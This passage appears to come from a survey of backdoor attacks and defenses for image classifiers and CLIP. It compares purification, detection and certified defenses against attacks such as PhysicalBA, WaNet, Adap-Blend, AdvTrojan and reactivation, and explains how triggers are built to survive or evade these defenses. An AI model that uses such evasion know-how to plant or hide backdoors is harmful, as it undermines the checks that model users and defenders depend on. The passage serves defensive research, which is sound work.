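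ShrinkPad tries to disable a patch by changing its size or position, but PhysicalBA's patch can survive those changes. On Imagenette, ShrinkPad raised the attack's success rate from 69.09% to 85.26%. PhysicalBA's training on transformed images also made the network better at recognizing shrunken objects, so on CIFAR-10 ShrinkPad lowered its clean accuracy by only 3 points, compared with 30 points for the BadNets network. Developers often train on transformed images for this benefit, so an honest developer with a poisoned data set could accidentally create a robust trigger.

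On GTSRB, ShrinkPad still reduced PhysicalBA's success rate to 3.04%. The network classified only 43.87% of shrunken clean signs correctly, so training had apparently not made it robust to shrinking.

It is less clear why DataElixir and SampDetox did so much worse against PhysicalBA on Imagenette, since neither relies on resizing. A network trained on transformed patches may still respond to whatever part of the patch these methods leave behind.

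There is less evidence on large models. Yu, Meerza and colleagues tested defenses for CLIP against BadCLIP, an attack with an almost invisible trigger. On Oxford Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs, the four methods that use diffusion reached poisoned accuracies between 90.40% and 93.30%, close to the 96.00% clean accuracy without a defense. ShrinkPad, the defense that needs the least computation, did about as well as the diffusion methods on Caltech101, at 91.00%, but reached only 51.30% on Oxford Pets.

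### Attackers who know the defense

A fair test should include attackers who know how the defense works and prepare for it. Two such attacks, PhysicalBA and the one Shi and colleagues tried on ZIP, exploit a transformation that the attacker can predict. In the attack on ZIP, purification activated the backdoor instead of disabling it, and varying the transformation helped only if the new one was different enough.

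FIRE has a similar weakness, because one of its two estimates of the trigger's effect comes from blurred and recolored copies of flagged images. Ahlers and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on similarly altered images may hardly react to the changes, which makes the estimate less useful. Their version without the altered copies is of little use on the first flagged image.

Other attacks target the assumption that the network represents triggered images differently from clean ones. Activation Clustering works only if poisoned samples form their own cluster, and in 2023 Qi and colleagues introduced attacks that weaken this separation. BackdoorBench includes one of them, Adap-Blend.

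Such attacks could also affect run-time detectors that read activations, such as AntidoteRT and TED++. FIRE instead assumes that the trigger shifts the network's representations of all images in roughly the same direction. This could still hold if the representation of a triggered cat image ended up among those of genuine horses. But if the network represented the cat and a horse identically at some layer, no correction at that layer could restore the cat classification.

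A defender may also believe that a backdoor is gone when it has only become harder to activate. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy note that reactivation attacks can restore a dormant backdoor with small changes to the input, citing a 2024 paper by Zhu, Liang and Wu whose title includes the phrase "false sense of security". A repaired network is therefore not necessarily safe once the original trigger stops working. This is a problem for unlearning, pruning and TTBD because their tests all relied on attack success with known triggers.

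Run-time purification doesn't depend on the backdoor being gone, so it could serve as a second line of defense behind a repaired network. Abbasi and colleagues recommend layered defenses of this kind. But methods that learn from earlier images would need time to adjust, because a modified trigger may not match AntidoteRT's rules, FIRE's average shift or TRIM's cache. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy mention reactivation as a reason not to make assumptions about the trigger, but they list no reactivation attacks among those they tested.

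The survey also describes AdvTrojan, an attack whose backdoor activates only when the attacker adds both the trigger and a perturbation calculated for the image at run time. The attack can bypass defenses that treat backdoors and such perturbations as separate threats.

An attacker who prepares for one kind of defense may become more vulnerable to another. STRIP and SCALE-UP look for predictions that survive changes to the image, so they can miss a fragile trigger, but such a trigger is easier to purify. STRIP did no better than guessing against WaNet, while ShrinkPad raised accuracy on WaNet's poisoned images from 3.90% to 65.63% in CIFAR-10 tests by Ahlers and colleagues. A trigger built to survive purification, such as PhysicalBA's, should be easier for STRIP to detect.

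A system that purifies only flagged images loses this advantage, because a fragile trigger that escapes the detector never reaches the purifier.

### What a guarantee covers

A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no trigger of a certain kind can defeat it, even if the attacker knows how the defense works. Abbasi and colleagues say these guarantees cover only restricted families of triggers, such as local patches, and list certifiable defenses among the gaps in current research.

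Some detectors guarantee a maximum false positive rate but put no limit on how many triggered images they miss. The survey mentions a 2023 statistical framework by Xian and colleagues that gives this guarantee for incoming images, and CleaNN uses Chebyshev's inequality for the same purpose. With such a guarantee, an operator knows how many false alarms to expect at most, provided that the clean images in use resemble those used to set the threshold.

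A defender can guarantee that a patch won't change an image's label if no single part of the image can decide that label. Suppose the defender cuts a 32 × 32 image into eight vertical strips, each four pixels wide, classifies each strip separately and takes a majority vote. A patch up to five pixels wide can touch at most two strips. If seven strips of a clean sign are classified as "stop" and one as "speed limit", the patch can change the vote to 5 to 3 at worst, and "stop" still wins. If the clean vote is 6 to 2, the patch could force a tie, so there is no guarantee for that image.

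The argument doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so it holds even for a network with a backdoor. It guarantees that the patch won't change the label, but the label may already have been wrong. This limitation is serious because each strip shows only an eighth of the sign, and many signs would be misread without any trigger. Wider strips would make the sign easier to read but leave fewer votes to outweigh the patch. The defender also has to run the classifier eight times per image. The guarantee doesn't cover Blended or WaNet, because a faint overlay or a warp touches every strip.
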